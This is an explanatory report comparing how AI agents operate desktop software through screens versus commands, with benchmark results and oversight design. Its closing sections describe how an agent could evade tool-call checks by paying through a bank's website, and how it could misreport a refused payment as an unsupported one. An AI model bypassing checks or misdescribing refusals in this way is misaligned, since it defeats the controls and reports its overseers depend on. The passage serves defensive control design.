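Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, note that most desktop applications have no general command-line interface (a way to operate a program by typing commands). The interfaces that do exist often cover only a few functions, such as importing and exporting files. Many applications also have a software development kit (SDK), a set of functions for outside programmers, but an agent has to write code to use it.

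An application's tools can also lack functions that a task needs. CLI-Anything, an open-source project, packages applications as sets of commands for agents. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined its commands for 18 applications and found that the commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of the results the researchers tested for. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, no command changed the general preferences. An agent that had to change the default sample format picked a setting with a similar name instead.

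Tools can't replace the screen in every task. *Learn from Move* (2026) points to benchmarks in which the agent needs information that a still view doesn't contain, or has to react as the interface changes.

### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

Zhou and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark gave both kinds of agent the same 440 tasks, with identical instructions, starting states and verifiers (software that inspects the files and settings at the end). One task was to create three audio tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order, and save the project. Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Command agents had to make every change through CLI-Anything's commands and could use the shell only to find and run those commands or to inspect files. An agent passed a task only if every check succeeded.

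The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, passed 48.2%. These are different models, and the command agent had the newer one. Three models took both versions of the test:

| Model | By screen | By command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

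With the same model, agents using the screen succeeded about twice as often as agents using commands. But GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so a better model can get much more out of incomplete tools.

Results also varied by type of work. GPT-5.5's command agent passed all the tasks in a game editor but 9.8% of those in a graphics debugger, while GPT-5.4's screen agent passed between 42.9% and 88.2% in every category. When the task was to draw a four-page diagram of a computer system, every command agent passed and every screen agent failed, because the screen agents ran out of steps partway through drawing the boxes. When the task was to add chapter labels to an audiobook, every screen agent passed and every command agent failed, because the commands didn't reliably save labels in the project.

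Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures from each kind of agent. Missing or faulty commands caused 93.8% of the command agent's failures. The screen agent's failures came from carrying out a procedure wrongly (61.3%) or not finding the right control (38.7%). Spelling out the menus and buttons for GPT-5.4 barely raised its pass rate on 176 tasks, from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it finished about a fifth faster.

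From an oversight perspective, a failure caused by a missing command can be fairly harmless. One agent had to relabel four objects in a design file. It found no command for this, reported that the task was impossible and left the labels unchanged. By contrast, a screen agent that fails halfway through a procedure may leave the changes it has already made in place.

### Adding the missing commands

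To find out how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair them in four stages, with a person approving each one:

1. The model read the verifier's code and the commands' code, and marked whether the commands could produce each result the verifier looks for.
2. It wrote or repaired commands wherever they could not, or could do so only in some cases.
3. It ran the new commands and used the verifier to confirm that every check could now succeed.
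4. It updated the instructions that tell agents which commands exist.

Coverage rose from 37.6% to 100%, and GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

The command agent's 69.3% is not comparable with the screen agent's 59.1%, because the command agent used a newer model and whoever built its new commands had seen how the test would be marked. The screen agents had no such help. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the 69.3% as an upper bound for this set of tasks. It does give a good estimate of how much the gaps had lowered GPT-5.5's score, about 21 percentage points.

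Even with a command available for every check, the agent failed 31% of the tasks. Its results on documents and spreadsheets got slightly worse after the repair. It still passed only 35.3% of the web browser tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 88.2% by screen. A complete set of tools doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose and combine them correctly.

A firm is in a better position than a benchmark designer because it is allowed to know the tasks beforehand. If its agent pays invoices every day, the firm can build and test tools for that task. The repaired score may be a reasonable guide to performance on such repetitive work, but not on requests nobody anticipated.

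### Scores on OSWorld

OSWorld, the collection of desktop tasks on which Foerster and colleagues tested their blind plans, has the longest record of scores. When it appeared in 2024, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%, as Zhu and Cai recount. In 2025, writing code gave agents a clear advantage. CoAct-1, which assigned each part of a task to a screen agent or to an agent that wrote scripts, reached 60.76%, the highest score at the time. It took about 10 steps per task, compared with 15 for leading screen agents.

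Screen agents have since passed both figures. According to *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% by May 2026. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, and 75.7% on a stricter version that also grades more than 2,800 intermediate goals. Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision and reasoning, which both matter for reading a screen.

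These scores are imprecise. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the test rejected a valid solution. The audit covered only failures, so it could not find runs that passed by mistake. The research group Epoch AI points out that OSWorld's tasks have changed over time, and that agents can complete much of the benchmark with little or no use of the graphical interface. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with a mouse than it appears.

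*Towards Universal Digital Agents* also tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on the OSWorld tasks. The agents were installed on the test machines and had no specialised way to control the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. An audit of the results raised the scores to 71.8% and 68.5%, 7 to 10 points below the same models' screen scores. The screen scores had no equivalent audit, and Qian's findings suggest that one would raise them too.

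The coding agents came this close using an ordinary shell, which is the hardest form of written action to check beforehand. Zhou and colleagues' command agents had a fixed list of commands, which is much easier to cover with rules, but they did far worse until someone added the missing commands. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference in results is only suggestive.

Safeguards can reduce success further. A screen agent lost much of its performance when its plan was fixed in advance. Typed programs helped slightly in TACIT's customer-service tests but did worse than ordinary tool calls in LACUNA's.

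### The same functions by screen and by text

In the tests so far, the screen and the tools gave agents access to different functions. Aggarwal and Welleck removed that difference in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026). They used four embodied tasks, in which an agent perceives or acts in a physical space, here simulated or recorded. For each task, they wrote a program with on-screen controls and a text interface to the same operations. The same Gemini Flash model used both interfaces.

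| Task | Text commands | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Find a place in a 3D building from a description | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark part of an object in a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the moving objects that a sentence describes in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

All scores are out of 100, but each task has its own measure. Agents scored higher with the screen in two tasks and with text commands in the other two, with no gap larger than four points. Gaps this small, on a subset of each competition's tasks, could be due to chance.

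The result suggests that a capable model no longer loses much accuracy by clicking when the controls are good. It is weaker evidence about office software, because Aggarwal and Welleck designed these programs for an agent to use, with the needed controls in view, whereas a setting in an accounting program may be three menus deep. The tasks are also visual, which may favour agents that work through a screen.

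Aggarwal and Welleck also report that on ApprenticeBench, which NeoCognition published on its website in 2026, the strongest agents did at least as well through graphical interfaces as through APIs. They give no figures or task details, so their own table is stronger evidence. They cite their own earlier work too, in which the advantage of API access shrank with successive Claude models.

### What is left of the case for tools

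In 2025, developers who wanted a reliable agent had a good reason to build tools for it, and the tools also made its calls easier to check. If screen agents perform as well, developers no longer have that reason. They may then connect agents to the screen because this works immediately with every program, and nobody will have built the operations that rules could refer to. The case for written actions would then depend mainly on checking and cost.

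An agent can use far more tokens working by screen than calling an API. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares the two on the same job in a web application's administration panel. The agent took 53 steps and 551,000 tokens by screen, and eight calls and 12,000 tokens through an API. The comparison covers only one job in one application, and Reflex has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes automatic generation of such APIs to developers.

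Time differed less in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where command agents took 15% to 44% less time per task than screen agents using the same model. Even this comparison is rough, because agents that give up early also take less time.

Cost alone may not persuade many developers. A firm that processes 200 invoices a month would pay little for either method, and falling prices shrink the difference in euros even if the ratio stays the same. Whoever builds the tools also has to be paid, unless software can build them.

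### Building tools automatically

Wu and colleagues' system, ANIS, from October 2026, builds a set of commands for an installed application without changing the application. It works in four steps:

1. ANIS collects possible operations from the running program, including its registered functions, the properties of its objects and its menu items.
2. A language model writes a call for each one, using the argument types and default values that the program reports.
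3. ANIS runs the call, saves the file and opens it again. It keeps the command only if its effect is visible in the reopened file.
4. It groups the commands by the objects they act on. For each value that a command can change, it looks for a way to read the value back.

Building the commands took 17 to 36 hours per application. ANIS can later combine commands that agents often use together. For instance, it combined five commands for laying out a printed map in QGIS, a mapping program, into one.

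Wu and colleagues tested the commands with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model on 368 tasks in eight applications. The scores are pass@3, the success rate over three attempts.

| Interface | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own SDK | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

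The comparison is fairer than the one with repaired commands in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. Wu and colleagues generated the commands for two of the eight applications only after they had designed ANIS, and didn't look at those commands before the test. ANIS beat the SDK in both applications. The combined commands came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so 72.3% is the more reliable figure.

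ANIS did worse than the SDK in two design programs, FreeCAD and Blender, where an operation often works only if the right objects already exist or are selected. The study didn't test a screen agent, so it doesn't show whether generated commands work better than clicking. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of CLI-Anything's failures, but ANIS produced more than 20 times as many commands, which shows that poor coverage isn't inherent in commands.

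When Wu and colleagues told agents not to use the commands that read values back, the agents' success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. These commands are especially useful for oversight because software that checks an agent's work could use them to compare the state before and after an action.

But a generated command isn't necessarily safe to permit. ANIS confirms that a command has a lasting effect but doesn't rule out others. A formal contract would have to list every possible effect, and whoever writes a rule set would have to decide which of several thousand commands an agent may use. Refusing all commands by default and allowing the few that a task needs would keep that work manageable.

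### Tools that services offer themselves

ANIS needs a program that it can run and inspect, so it can't build tools for the firm's bank, and the bank has to offer them itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives services a common way to offer tools. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, and any agent software that supports the standard can discover and call them. A website's owner can therefore build one set of tools for many kinds of agent.

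A July 2026 revision lets a server request more information or a confirmation partway through a call, as Zhu and Cai describe. The agent's software controls how that request appears to the user. A bank could use this to hold a payment until the customer has seen the payee and the amount, much like the confirmation page on its website.

MCP standardises how software exchanges calls, but Zhu and Cai point out that it doesn't establish that a tool is safe, that the agent has only the access it needs, or that a completed call achieved what the user wanted. A service's owner also decides which calls to offer, so if a bank offers payments but not refunds, an agent that needs a refund has to use the bank's website.

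### Agents that use both

An agent that uses both tools and the screen can reach more than one that uses tools alone, and it can also perform better. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) cites an earlier study on WebArena, a set of replica websites, in which agents with APIs beat agents that only browsed, and agents with both did best. In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a single agent to mix API calls and screen actions.

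These systems leave the choice of route to the agent. A firm that relies on checks should make that choice itself for any action that matters. For the invoice agent, it might decide as follows:

| Action | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Tool call only | The rules need the payee and the sum |
| Look up an order in an old program without tools | Screen, with a login that can only read | The agent can't change anything |
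| Enter an invoice in that program | Screen, with a check of the filled-in fields | The firm can correct a mistake later |
| Add a payee at the bank | A person does it | A new payee widens what the payment rule allows |

The guarantees of rules, types and proofs all depend on complete mediation, which fails if the agent can also pay through the bank's website. Website payments can also make the checks on other payments unreliable. Suppose the agent pays 400 euros through the website, and the software that checks tool calls keeps its own running total. That total is still 0, so the software allows two tool calls that pay 480 euros each. The firm has spent 1,360 euros, although each checked call complied with the daily limit of 1,000. The software could prevent this error by taking the total from the bank's records, provided they update immediately.

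An agent may fall back to the screen because no tool exists for an operation or because a check has just refused its call. Only a missing tool justifies the switch, and the model shouldn't judge which case applies, since it could describe a refused payment as an unsupported one. The firm can avoid classifying each attempt by blocking the bank's website in the agent's browser. A person then has to handle anything the bank offers only on its website, such as refunds.
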